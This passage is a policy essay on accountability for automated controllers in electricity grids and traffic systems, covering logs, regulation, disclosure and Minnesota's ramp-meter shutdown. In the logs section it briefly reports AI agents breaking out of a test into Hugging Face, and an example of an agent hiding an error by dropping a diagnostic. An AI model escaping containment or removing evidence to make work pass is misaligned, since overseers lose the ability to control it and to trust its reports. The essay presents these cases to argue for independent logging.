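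Officials may be unable to recover such a choice later. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who used public-records requests to ask about six algorithmic programmes at 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm, including the weights, and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve.

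Agencies can also deny that they are making policy. The US tax authority has described its predictive modelling as internal enforcement policy that needs no public feedback. CAISO similarly called its penalty prices implementation details, but FERC rejected that position. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, calls the design of mandatory government software a form of "invisible policymaking".

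Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat these purchases as policymaking. They also propose "contestable design", in which a system exposes its value-laden settings and keeps people involved as it changes. SCOOT's pedestrian priority levels come fairly close to this, but they make no difference until someone with authority decides to adjust them, and London made little use of them at first.

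A full public process for every purchase would be wasteful, and The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that the proposal does not require one. A city could reserve the process for products that change who waits or who loses power. New detectors might qualify because they determine whether the controller counts pedestrians, but new signal lamps would not. A bigger difficulty is that the proposal relies on the law governing public agencies, while PG&E and many other utilities are private companies. Their regulators would have to impose similar duties on them.

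### From general goals to instant commands

Lawmakers usually choose between a precise rule, such as a 50 mph speed limit, and a general standard, such as a duty to drive safely. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to make this choice unnecessary. A legislature would state its goals, and machines would translate them into "micro-directives", simple commands for each possible situation. The speed signs near Nashville already work somewhat like this, because their controllers turn broad aims into a number drivers can follow. A flexible export limit does the same for a home's solar panels.

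Casey and Niblett argue that micro-directives would have the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. This may well be true for drivers, who would no longer have to guess what "safely" means. But a legislature can ask for fewer crashes and less delay without deciding how much delay is acceptable to prevent one crash. The machine cannot choose a speed limit until somebody sets that number or training settles it implicitly. The hardest part of the value choice therefore falls to whoever builds the system that turns the legislature's goals into speed limits, and the legislature may never vote on it.

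### Values laundering and the case for explicit numbers

"Values laundering" means presenting a contested value choice as a neutral technical result. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes this as a risk when AI systems appear to settle questions on which reasonable people who accept the same facts still disagree. Caputo distinguishes these questions from routine decisions under clear criteria and from technical rules that depend on scientific evidence.

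Grid work involves routine tasks, technical decisions and value choices. Checking that an outage request is complete is routine, while setting the frequency that triggers load shedding takes engineering evidence. Which district should lose power first is largely a question of values, and an optimiser's answer is optimal only for the weights it was given. Laufer (2023) warns that using optimisation to justify action without the necessary context can lead to ethically dubious decisions. If a council tells a resident that software has optimised a junction, the resident still needs to know whose delay the software minimised.

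The best argument for explicit numbers is that human habit can hide values just as well. Dutch officials once gave some female students smaller grants, reasoning that they could sew their own clothes. A formula that multiplied women's grants by 0.8 would have left written evidence for a court. Likewise, outsiders could challenge the priority for wheel-throughs because CAISO had written down its penalty prices. If control-room staff had favoured the same traders out of habit, outsiders might never have been able to prove it. Zouridis and colleagues credit automation with removing individual officials' prejudices from the allocation of public benefits.

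This argument works only if people can find the numbers. Zouridis and colleagues describe two Dutch systems in which computers decided 77% of child benefit applications and about 90% of income tax returns. The content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable", and even IT experts could not isolate them, because staff had kept adding to old software for years. Both systems made their decisions by conventional calculation, without machine learning.

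Although a learned controller has no written list of priorities, testers can run it through thousands of simulated situations and record who waits, which they could not do with a police officer directing traffic. Caputo suggests that AI could also identify who would win and lose under each option before a democratic body chooses. Explicit numbers are better than habit when the public can read them or when outsiders can test the controller. A secret formula like SCOOT's loses much of that advantage.

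### Human approval of AI advice

Grid operators that adopt AI often promise that a person will make the final decision. How much protection this gives depends on how well that person can challenge the system's advice. *The social consequences of AI delegation* says that this requires time, information, incentives and mental engagement. Without them, the person may approve the advice without evaluating it, because the system has already framed the problem and supplied the alternatives and the default answer.

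By the early 1980s, for example, officials at the Dutch student-grant office were still formally responsible for each grant, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice the officials "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer made routine decisions without them.

In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for grid control rooms. Today, when a line is overloaded, engineers think of possible remedies themselves, such as rerouting power or changing a power station's output, and test them in a simulator. The assistant would recommend remedies and learn from the operators' feedback. Its goals would include relieving overloads, using more renewable power and reducing the operators' workload.

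An operator who accepts a recommendation also accepts some balance between these goals, perhaps without noticing. This could get worse if the assistant learns from feedback and counts each acceptance as agreement, because operators who accept advice in a hurry would then reinforce that balance.

Conventional software can check part of the advice. Khuhro reports that PNNL, a US national laboratory, has described agents that test a recommended action by calculating what would happen if other equipment then failed. This test can catch a dangerous plan, but it doesn't measure fairness, so a plan that cuts off district A and one that cuts off district B may both pass.

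Most of the published detail about California's outage-review agents comes from their vendor, OATI, and needs independent confirmation. Khuhro, an OATI executive, says more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests arrive each day and take about 40 hours of analysts' time to review. That is less than three and a half minutes per request, so analysts had little time for each one even before the agents.

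The agents also influence what reviewers read. An OATI vice president told Latitude Media that the system could pick out the three most important documents from hundreds, and the most important paragraphs within them. This would reduce searching, but a reviewer who opens only those three won't notice if a fourth one mattered. The pilot's first measure of success was the time operators spent on reviews, which would also fall if reviewers stopped checking the agents' work.

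Khuhro doesn't give the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, and neither do Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who wrote CAISO's account of the pilot. Even a high share could hide over-reliance on the agents. Suppose 10 out of 500 requests are dangerous, and the agents flag 9 of them along with 41 harmless ones. A careful reviewer rejects the 41 harmless flags, which is 82% of the total. That looks like strong independent judgement, but nobody reviews the tenth dangerous request, because the agents didn't flag it. CAISO could measure over-reliance more directly by including faulty requests that the agents had missed in a test and counting how many the reviewers found.

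Groothuis and Svensson, cited by Bovens and Zouridis, found some evidence of over-reliance in government offices that used expert systems, which are programs that apply written rules to a case. The legal quality of decisions rose strongly when the software fully supported them, but most errors occurred where its support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much. Advice on grid outages is often incomplete too, because the agents check some features of a request and leave the rest to people. The study dates from 2000 and didn't involve control rooms, so it is a reason to test the new tools but doesn't prove that they fail.

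City engineers are in a better position when they review signal timings suggested by Google's Green Light project. The project bases its recommendations on driving data from Google Maps, and the city decides whether to adopt them. Engineers can visit the junction before deciding, and a timing they accept stays in place until somebody changes it. Their approval is therefore a design-time choice, made without the pressure of an emergency. However, driving data can show that cars stop too often but not how long pedestrians wait to cross, so engineers need their own information about pedestrians to judge the trade-off between drivers' and pedestrians' delays.

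### Decisions too fast to approve

A simple calculation shows when approval stops being a real choice. In their work on control rooms, Mussi and colleagues give each decision a "Last Time To Decide":

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect automatically in 20 minutes, and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output. The operator has 8 minutes to decide. If the assistant takes 1 minute to make a recommendation and the operator takes 5 to test it, 2 minutes remain to find an alternative. If the power station needs 18 minutes, the operator has only 2 minutes to decide, and has to accept the recommendation untested or risk losing the line.

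Relays act too quickly for an operator to approve each shutoff. A fast-trip device cuts the power within a tenth of a second, while a person needs about twice as long just to react to a flash of light. Waiting for approval would let the fault continue.

Human approval can also be impractical when there are too many decisions. The 67 speed-limit controllers near Nashville each make a decision every 30 seconds, or 134 a minute in total. Even at five seconds per decision, approving them all would take 12 people working without a break.

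With controllers like these, people can approve the settings, limits and test results in advance, and afterwards they can examine what happened. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar role in highly automated train rescheduling, where supervisors would adjust the priorities and delay thresholds while the system made the individual changes. This would give supervisors more influence over general policy and less over particular trains.

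This makes checking the settings more important, because nobody can catch a mistake when the controller acts. SP Distribution's wrong relay setting apparently went unnoticed until it cut off customers in 2019.

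## Records, reports and legal duties

When a controller acts too fast for anyone to approve its decisions, the people affected can only question them afterwards. Getting a useful answer depends on what was recorded, who may see the record and what action those with access can take.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum could be a regulator, a court or an elected council. The three parts don't always occur together. In *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, debate "may ensue" after the actor explains its conduct, and the consequences can be rewards as well as penalties.

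The dispute over California's penalty prices had all three parts: CAISO had to defend its prices, traders and neighbouring states could challenge them, and FERC made CAISO publish them. PG&E explains its fast-trip outages in monthly reports, but a bad month has no automatic consequence. People walking in Pittsburgh could complain about the walk buttons, but they apparently had no right to learn how the software counted pedestrians.

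An automated controller does not bear the consequences of its decisions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that human operators know a bad shortcut may damage their careers, and that this knowledge affects what they choose. Engineers can retrain an AI system or switch it off, but it has no professional standing to lose, so the penalty falls on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben is writing about AI agents in scientific computing, but the same is true of a relay. There must therefore be records that connect what the controller did with whoever chose its settings.

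### What a decision log has to hold

In the earlier example of two feeders, an optimiser took all 10 megawatts from feeder A because A's weight was 1.00 and B's was 1.01. Suppose the log entry for that evening is "10 MW shed on feeder A, supply shortage". The entry is accurate, but someone on feeder A would need a fuller log to learn why their street lost power and the next one didn't.

| What the log holds | In this example | What a reader can check |
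|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Demand of 20 MW on A and 30 MW on B, and a shortage of 10 MW | Whether a cut was necessary |
| Settings in force | Weights of 1.00 and 1.01, and who last changed them | Who made the value choice, and when |
| Software version | The release of the optimiser that was running | Whether a later test uses the same program |
| Alternatives | Cutting B would have scored 10.10, against 10.00 for A | How close the decision was |
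| Who could intervene | The shift supervisor, who had four minutes | Whether a person could have stopped it |

The alternatives a controller rejected are the easiest part of a record to leave out, because the controller doesn't need them once it has acted. They matter most when it has to cut power somewhere, because they would show an investigator how close the choice was between cutting off one area and another.

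Decisions by fixed-rule controllers take the fewest records to explain. A relay's setting and a trace of the frequency are enough to show why it opened, and investigators of the Iberian blackout could time the loss of individual groups of generators to the second. Explaining an optimiser's decision also requires its weights, limits and penalty prices. For a learned controller, engineers can keep a copy of the policy and rerun it on the same measurements. If the policy has no random element, it will repeat its action, and they can vary one measurement at a time to find out what would have changed it. To explain why the policy has its priorities, they also need the reward and a description of the training.

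The actions of language-model agents are the hardest to reconstruct. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI systems are difficult to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies, as well as on models that may answer the same request differently each time. Rerunning an agent is therefore a poor way to find out what it did. The log has to keep the agent's original answer, the documents it read and each tool it used. If the agent depends on a vendor's model, the utility also needs to know which version was running, and the vendor may since have withdrawn that version.

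Few utilities seem ready for this. Wilden quotes an expert who said in October 2026 that most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why, though this is one person's judgement and not a survey result. An opinion piece in Utility Dive describes a similar gap in security monitoring. A typical system might flag 10,000 events a day, which an AI tool cuts to 500 for staff to examine. Auditors who enforce the grid's security standards may want to know why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, and according to the piece most utilities couldn't tell them. A log that covers only the alerts sent to staff would omit the more dangerous mistake, dismissing a real threat, just as California's outage reviewers could miss a request that the agents had not flagged.

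Storing all this takes little space for conventional and learned controllers. The speed-limit controllers near Nashville made about 35 million decisions in six months. At one kilobyte per decision, the records would take up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Reading the logs can cost far more than storing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team had to use AI to read them, which cost roughly $400,000, and was still unsure whether its AI was describing the other agents truthfully. An agent that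 checks outage requests leaves far fewer records, but a state regulator could not pay for many investigations like METR's. Utilities should therefore organise their logs around the questions people will ask, such as which feeders were off for more than four hours.

It also matters who writes the log. DeBardeleben argues that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. In DeBardeleben's example, an agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation could make the run finish by dropping the diagnostic that shows the physics is wrong, which would also remove the evidence of the error. For a utility, this would mean that separate software records what an agent reads and does, and that the agent can't edit the record.

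Even a complete log only supplies material for an explanation. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information other people have to understand and act on, and that how effective this is depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods.

### New York's inventory

The New York Public Service Commission has gone further than most regulators in asking for such information. On 17 September 2026 it opened an inquiry into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Besides the full inventory of uses, utilities must disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will then compare these with widely accepted AI governance frameworks to judge whether they are adequate (Utility Dive, 2026).

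New York utilities have to report their AI use twice a year, and the first filings were due within 60 days, by about mid-November. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), they must also state the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data.

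This arrangement supplies two of Bovens's three parts fairly well, since the utilities must explain themselves to a body that can question them. It is less clear whether it supplies the third, consequences. The commission can penalise a utility that ignores its orders, but the press accounts mention no penalty for honestly reporting a poor practice. That may be sensible in a first round, because utilities are more likely to disclose a problem if they won't immediately be penalised for it.

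The public may see less of the inventory than the commission does. New York normally posts such filings on a public docket, but companies can ask the commission to withhold trade secrets and sensitive details about infrastructure. The inventory's usefulness to customers will depend largely on how many requests the commission grants.

A bigger limitation is what counts as AI. The order's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting its surroundings to meet objectives that people set. Read literally, this would include an optimiser like California's market software. But a utility that has to choose between "classical machine learning" and "generative AI" will probably leave out its conventional software, and certainly its feeder lists. Feeder lists determine who loses power in a shortage far more often than any AI model does. *New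 York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists outage modelling among the growing uses, and this is the use most likely to affect who gets power back first.

The division between classical and generative models is also too coarse. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) propose that two systems belong in different categories if they have different implications for values such as transparency and accountability. Their five types are hand-coded systems, whose rules people write; glass-box systems, which learn rules that people can read; black-box systems, which learn rules that people can't read; general-purpose systems, such as language models; and agents. "Classical machine learning" includes both glass-box and black-box systems, although an auditor could read the rules of a glass-box system but would have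 to test a black-box system from outside.

Rystrøm and colleagues also warn against assuming that readable rules are fair or easy to follow. Thousands of simple rules can interact in ways that nobody can keep track of. A rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months looks neutral, but may exclude women who have taken maternity leave. Feeder lists that exempt hospitals from power cuts can also favour some districts over others, because hospitals cluster in certain districts.

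The commission could fix much of this by adding a question to the form. For each system, automated or not, the utility would state whether its output can change who loses power, for how long, or in what order crews restore it. The question would cover the feeder lists and exclude most customer-service chatbots.

New York's experience with its own agencies suggests that someone should check what organisations report about their AI. A law signed in December 2024 requires state agencies to review how they use AI and publish reports, according to Insurance Journal's *New York State Government to Monitor Its AI Use* (2024). News From The States found well-publicised systems missing from the state's inventory. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools for checking documents and translating forms but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The State Police did not appear in the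 inventory, although contract records show that they use an AI threat monitor that another agency had listed. A regulator can likewise check a utility's inventory against its contracts, which the utility often has to produce anyway when it asks to raise its prices.

### British guidance and dispatch data

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has relied on guidance that creates no new duties. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) asks companies to aim for AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and suggests how they should organise governance, risk assessment and staff skills. Companies must still meet their licence conditions, so Ofgem could act if an AI system led one to break them.

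The guidance is useful to a company that wants to behave well and hasn't thought about AI before. It does little to hold companies accountable, because they don't have to report whether they followed it. "Fair" also has several meanings in load shedding, as the two-feeder calculation showed, and each company can choose which one to use.

Britain does better with a narrower kind of record, which shows the generators and batteries that the grid operator chooses. Their owners state their prices for raising or lowering output at short notice, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) normally takes the cheapest offers that meet its needs. The industry calls it a skip when NESO passes over a cheaper unit for a more expensive one.

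Suppose NESO needs 50 megawatts for half an hour, which is 25 megawatt-hours. A battery is available at £90 per megawatt-hour and a gas power station at £110. If NESO picks the gas station, customers pay an extra £500 and the battery's owner loses the sale. NESO may have a good reason, such as a full power line between the battery and the customers, or too little charge in the battery. But staff under pressure may also pick the gas station for a bad reason, such as finding it quicker to instruct one large power station than a dozen small batteries.

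Battery owners complained for years that the control room skipped them too often. NESO hired the consultancy LCP Delta to define a measure of skipping, and now publishes skip rates and the reasons for choices that look out of order.

The skip rate depends on which skips the measure excludes. If batteries offer 200 megawatts more cheaply than the units NESO ends up using, and NESO takes only 80, it has skipped 120 megawatts, or 60%. But if 80 of those 120 were behind a full transmission line, NESO could fairly exclude them. It would then have skipped 40 of the remaining 120, or 33%. Both figures are correct. An operator that wanted to look good could keep adding exclusions until the rate approached zero, so operators should publish each excluded case and the reason for it, along with the rate.

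This comes closer to full accountability than the AI guidance does, because the operator explains its choices, owners can dispute the explanation with their own data, and Ofgem reviews the operator's performance. It works partly because battery companies have money at stake and can afford analysts. Households have neither, but a regulator could use the same method on their behalf. After rotating outages, a network company would list the feeders it could have cut but didn't, with a reason for each.

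### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is the most detailed law on the subject, and it appears to cover grids and roads. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems used as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Most of the controllers that ration power and green time today probably fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, which excludes relays and pre-timed signals. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition also exclude many conventional optimisation methods, so traffic software like SCOOT may well fall outside the Act too.

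A learned controller counts as AI but may not count as a safety component. The Act's introductory text says these components directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function. A learned controller for load shedding would have a good chance of qualifying, because its purpose is to prevent the grid from collapsing. A learned traffic signal that only shortens queues determines how long everyone waits, but it might not qualify, because the law deals more with accidents than with who gets what.

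Three important duties do not apply to critical infrastructure even where the system is high-risk:

| Duty | Most high-risk systems on the list | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Yes | Yes |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Yes | Yes, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption |
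| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | Yes, for public bodies and private providers of public services | Exempt |
| Register the system in an EU database (Article 49) | Yes | National registration instead |
| Explain a decision to a person it seriously affects (Article 86) | Yes | Exempt |

There are reasonable arguments for two of these exceptions. A public European list of the software that protects power grids would help saboteurs. And when a feeder is switched off, a single decision that wasn't about any particular household cuts power to 3,000 of them, so explaining it to each one individually would be a waste of effort. One public explanation would be enough, but the Act doesn't require it.

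The exemption from the rights assessment is much harder to defend. In the assessment, a public service must describe who the system will affect, what harm it could do to them, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. The feeder lists in Britain and Texas lacked this information. The organisation sends its results to a national authority, so the assessment would not have to reveal the location of anything. The network company would only have to consider, before a shortage, who lives on its feeders.

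The remaining duties are owed to national regulators, who can demand logs and documents. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Each country decides how far it will fine public bodies, so a city's traffic department may face smaller fines than a private utility. Anyone can complain to the regulator about a suspected breach, but residents have little evidence to offer if they can't find out that a system exists or what it did.

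The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. It is long enough for investigators who arrive soon after a blackout, but a resident who notices after two winters that their street always loses power first may find that the first winter's logs are gone.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. The duties will cover systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private utility therefore has some reason to install a learned controller before the deadline and avoid significant changes to its design afterwards.

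### American states and public registers

The United States has no general federal equivalent, and state laws on AI in critical infrastructure are limited. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, requires anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical facility to write a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. They can write it after deployment and don't have to publish it, so the law barely provides even the first of Bovens's parts. A 2024 California law requires the state's emergency services office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to infrastructure, but it doesn't require utilities to explain particular decisions.

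Older rules that don't mention AI do more. NERC's mandatory security standards come with audits, and FERC can approve fines of more than $1 million a day for a violation. Texas's law on large customers and CAISO's tariff are public and determine who loses power. This is a good reason to define legal duties by the outcome, so that they apply whether a relay, an optimiser or a language model produced it.

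Public algorithm registers document the software itself. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022. An entry typically describes what a system is for, what data it uses, how people supervise it and who to contact. Britain has a similar standard, which is compulsory for central government departments but not for local councils. It also does not cover the private companies that run most of Britain's electricity networks.

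A register would let residents find out whether software controls the lights on their street. It wouldn't record why they waited two minutes on Friday, and no one would have to answer if they asked. Registers also depend on officials to fill them in and can have gaps, as New York's inventory does. They are most useful to people who have other ways to hold officials to account, such as a councillor who reads that the signals detect only vehicles and asks the traffic department about it.

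Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the research papers they examined contained broader conclusions about AI in government than the systems studied could support. Readers can make the same mistake when a register entry describes a system only as "AI" or "algorithm", so each entry should at least name the type of controller.

### How much to keep secret

Utilities have a serious argument against publishing everything. Someone planning an attack could use details such as which substations supply hospitals, where the relays are and which frequency opens each one. *New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps to Protect Critical Energy Infrastructure*, a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ on a separate proceeding that the commission opened in June 2025, describes utilities as a significant and growing target for cyberattacks.

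The argument that disclosure is dangerous covers less than utilities sometimes suggest. PG&E prints a rotating outage block number on its customers' bills, and one of the numbers means the circuit is normally exempt. British households can look up their block for planned emergency disconnections by postcode. PG&E's public reports identify the circuits that lost power under its fast-trip settings. If this much disclosure is safe in California, a utility elsewhere should have to explain why it would be dangerous on its own grid.

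The case for secrecy about who lost power is even weaker after an outage, because people on the affected streets already know, though they don't know how their outage compares with others. A full record of every cut could let an attacker identify the exempt feeders by elimination, so it makes some sense to publish the record by district or after a delay.

District averages can hide how unevenly outages are distributed. In a district with ten equal feeders, the average outage is 2 hours whether every feeder is off for 2 hours or one is off for 20 hours and the rest stay on. A utility that reports by district should therefore also report the longest outage and the number of feeders whose outages exceeded a set limit. Any reporting delay should be short enough for people to object before the next winter.

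The second worry is that someone will game a public rule. A developer who knows that Texas's main duties begin at 75 megawatts might plan a 74-megawatt data centre. Hidden rules can be gamed too, but only by insiders. A large power trader, unlike a household, can infer a penalty price from years of market results. Publication also makes some gaming easier to catch, because neighbours are the people most likely to notice if a warehouse gets itself listed as a critical site.

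Trade secrets are the main obstacle to disclosure in traffic systems. TRL and other developers have a legitimate interest in stopping rivals from copying their software, but residents need to know how the software affects them, which seldom requires seeing the formula. A city can publish the average and longest waits for drivers, bus passengers, cyclists and pedestrians at each junction without revealing any code. If its sensors don't count pedestrians, it could have someone time their waits by hand.

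One way to divide the information would be as follows.

| Information | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|
| Rules for exempting feeders, weights and penalty prices | Everyone, before they take effect |
| The block a home belongs to | The household, at any time |
| Length of outages by district, with the longest | Everyone, within about three months |
| Waits at junctions for each type of road user | Everyone, at least once a year |
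| Names of critical sites, relay locations and individual relay settings | The regulator only |
| Source code and trained policies | Independent auditors who agree to keep them confidential |

Critics can fairly object that disclosing information only to the regulator, as in the last two rows, requires the public to trust the regulator. Since 2020 FERC and NERC have kept cases about breaches of the grid's security standards confidential, including the names of the companies they penalise. This protects utilities that are still fixing a weakness, but customers can't tell whether their own utility is careless or whether the regulator is lenient. FERC and NERC could publish each company's name a year or two after it has fixed the problem, when an attacker could no longer use the information. For exempt sites, the regulator could publish the number of each type, how many it checked and how many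 it removed from the list.

Cities and utilities have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract. A clause that gives them the logs, a right to test the software and permission to publish the results costs little while several vendors are competing, but it may cost a great deal once one vendor's system runs a thousand junctions.

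## Stopping or changing a controller in public

Better records help people object to a controller's past decisions, but they don't prevent it from repeating them. In October 2000, the US state of Minnesota switched off about 430 traffic signals on motorway ramps in Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Its legislature had ordered the shutdown to find out whether the signals did any good.

### Ramp meters and the people who wait at them

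A ramp meter is a traffic signal on the slip road to a motorway, and it typically lets in one car per green light. It breaks up groups of cars that would otherwise merge all at once. It also limits entry to keep the traffic reaching a bottleneck just below what the road can carry.

ALINEA, a classic metering rule that Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, set out to improve, shows how simple such a controller can be:

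new inflow = previous inflow + K × (target occupancy − measured occupancy)

Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is over a detector on the motorway, and K sets how strongly the meter reacts. When the motorway fills up, the meter lets in fewer cars. The meter is a fixed-rule controller whose formula has no term for the queue on the ramp.

The Twin Cities used a different rule, but the people running it had much the same priorities. By the late 1990s some drivers were waiting more than 20 minutes to get onto the motorway. The transport researcher David Levinson writes in *Metering Motoring* (streets.mn, 2014) that engineers at the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) did not see ramp delay as an important measure. MnDOT's chief ramp meter engineer told a newspaper that drivers with no faster route should "change jobs or change houses".

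The engineers argued that total delay falls if the motorway carries more cars at higher speeds, even though some people wait longer. The same argument appears in a reply to one complaint, in the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *Correspondence of Ted Volk*. Drivers from Edina could not enter freely, according to the reply, if that lengthened trips for people in Richfield.

*Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* (Levinson and Zhang, 2004) found that ramp metering on one motorway helped drivers who travelled more than three exits and hurt those who travelled three or fewer. *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters* (Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh, 2004) found that the most efficient way to run the meters was also the least equitable.

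A likely reason is that cars from some ramps add more to a bottleneck than cars from others. Suppose every car from the nearest ramp passes through the bottleneck, but half of those from a ramp further back leave the motorway first. To keep ten cars a minute out of the bottleneck, the meters can hold back ten a minute at the near ramp or twenty at the far one. Holding back ten is more efficient, but it puts the whole delay on the near ramp.

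### The shutdown

Dick Day, a state senator from a town outside the metered area, campaigned to turn the ramp meters off. MnDOT's engineers predicted a catastrophe if that happened. The department commissioned three university studies, none of which involved a shutdown, but in May 2000 the legislature required a shutdown. The Minnesota Legislature's *Laws of Minnesota for 2000* (2000) required the transport commissioner to set every meter to flashing yellow for a period of the commissioner's choosing and to report by 1 February 2001. The commissioner could still restrict a ramp for public safety.

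MnDOT hired consultants for $651,600, and two committees oversaw them. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) describes the study design. The team measured traffic on four motorway corridors for five weeks with the meters working normally. The meters were then off from 16 October until 8 December. The team excluded the first week of the shutdown, while drivers adjusted, and measured for the next five. During the shutdown the meters flashed yellow, as they already did outside rush hours, so drivers knew what the signal meant. The cameras, message signs and crash response kept working throughout.

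| Measure at peak times | Effect of turning the meters off |
|---|---|
| Traffic volume on the motorways | 9% lower |
| Vehicle-miles travelled on the motorways in the heaviest traffic | 14% lower |
| Time to drive a stretch of about nine miles | 22% (2.5 minutes) longer |
| Average wait at a metered ramp | Down from 2.3 minutes to almost nothing |
| Unpredictability of motorway travel times | 91% higher |
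| Crashes on metered motorways and ramps | 476, against 377 expected for the season |

With the meters off, the average driver at a metered ramp therefore saved 2.3 minutes of waiting but lost 2.5 minutes on the motorway. Spread over nine miles, the loss is about 17 seconds a mile, so a driver with an average wait would break even on a trip of about eight miles. Someone who had been waiting 20 minutes would have to drive 72 miles before the meters saved them any time. Only 54% of peak travellers in the test corridors routinely met a working meter, and most of the others got a slower motorway with no shorter wait to offset it.

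The evaluation put the meters' net benefit to travellers at $40 million a year, and the cost of providing and running them at $2.6 million a year. Only $247,000 of the benefit came from shorter ordinary travel times. Fewer unexpected delays were worth $25.4 million and fewer crashes $18.2 million, while extra fuel cost $8 million. The meters mainly made journeys safer and easier to predict, and drivers who complained that they barely shortened the average journey were roughly right.

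The crash figure is the least certain because it comes from a single autumn. The team estimated that there would be 377 crashes from how much crashes had risen between the same weeks in earlier years. If the weather in late 2000 was worse than usual, some of the 99 extra crashes were not caused by switching off the meters. streets.mn mentions weather as a reason for extending the test. Switching off one corridor at a time, in random order, would have helped separate the effect of the weather from that of the meters and exposed fewer people to the risk, although some traffic would have spilled over between corridors.

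The evaluation found that peak speeds fell by about seven miles per hour. MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* later reported the drop as 7%, and CBS News' *What Are The Benefits Of Ramp Meters?* repeated that figure. A 7% drop in speed is too small to lengthen a journey by 22%.

The team also interviewed 1,500 people by telephone, half before the shutdown and half during it. Most of the second group thought traffic had got worse. Even so, the share of people in the test corridors who wanted to go back to the old system fell from about 20% to 10%, while the share who wanted the meters off for good stayed at about 20%. Support for keeping the meters but changing them rose from 60% to 70%, a majority view that a vote between "on" and "off" would have hidden.

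### The four-minute limit

MnDOT turned meters back on in December with faster green lights and shorter hours, but left some off. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), travel times in 2001 were 5 to 10% longer than under full metering. But support for a complete shutdown fell to about 14%.

In 2002 MnDOT brought in automatic timing that limited waits to four minutes on local ramps and two on ramps between motorways. *Density Adaptive Metering*, part of the documentation for IRIS, the state's traffic software, explains how the current version enforces such a limit. Every 30 seconds the software works out how fast it must release cars to get each one through in time. With a four-minute limit, if 12 cars have been waiting for three minutes, the meter must release at least 12 a minute, even if the motorway is already full.

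The limit changed what the meters do when the two goals conflict. Drivers sometimes ask why a meter is running fast when the motorway is at a standstill, and MnDOT's *Ramp meters* answers that it has to balance motorway flow against ramp waits and queues on local streets. Anyone can check whether the limit is being met by timing the wait at a meter. MnDOT can probably change the limit without going back to the legislature, because the 2000 act only ordered the test and the department describes the limit as policy. A summary by the state's local road research board, LRRB's *Improving Minneapolis/St. Paul's Ramp Metering System for Smoother Traffic Flow*, calls it Minnesota law in one place and MnDOT policy in another.

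A cap protects the drivers who wait longest but doesn't share out the delay below it. Riehl and colleagues propose a small addition to ALINEA that does. Each meter compares its own inflow with a weighted average of its neighbours', and lets in more cars if it has been releasing fewer than they have. They tested this in a simulation of Amsterdam's ring road:

| Control | Total delay | Average delay for drivers from the worst-off ramp | Vehicles that set off |
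|---|---|---|---|
| No metering | 3,591 hours | 550 seconds | 44,994 |
| ALINEA | 2,230 hours | 330 seconds | 44,812 |
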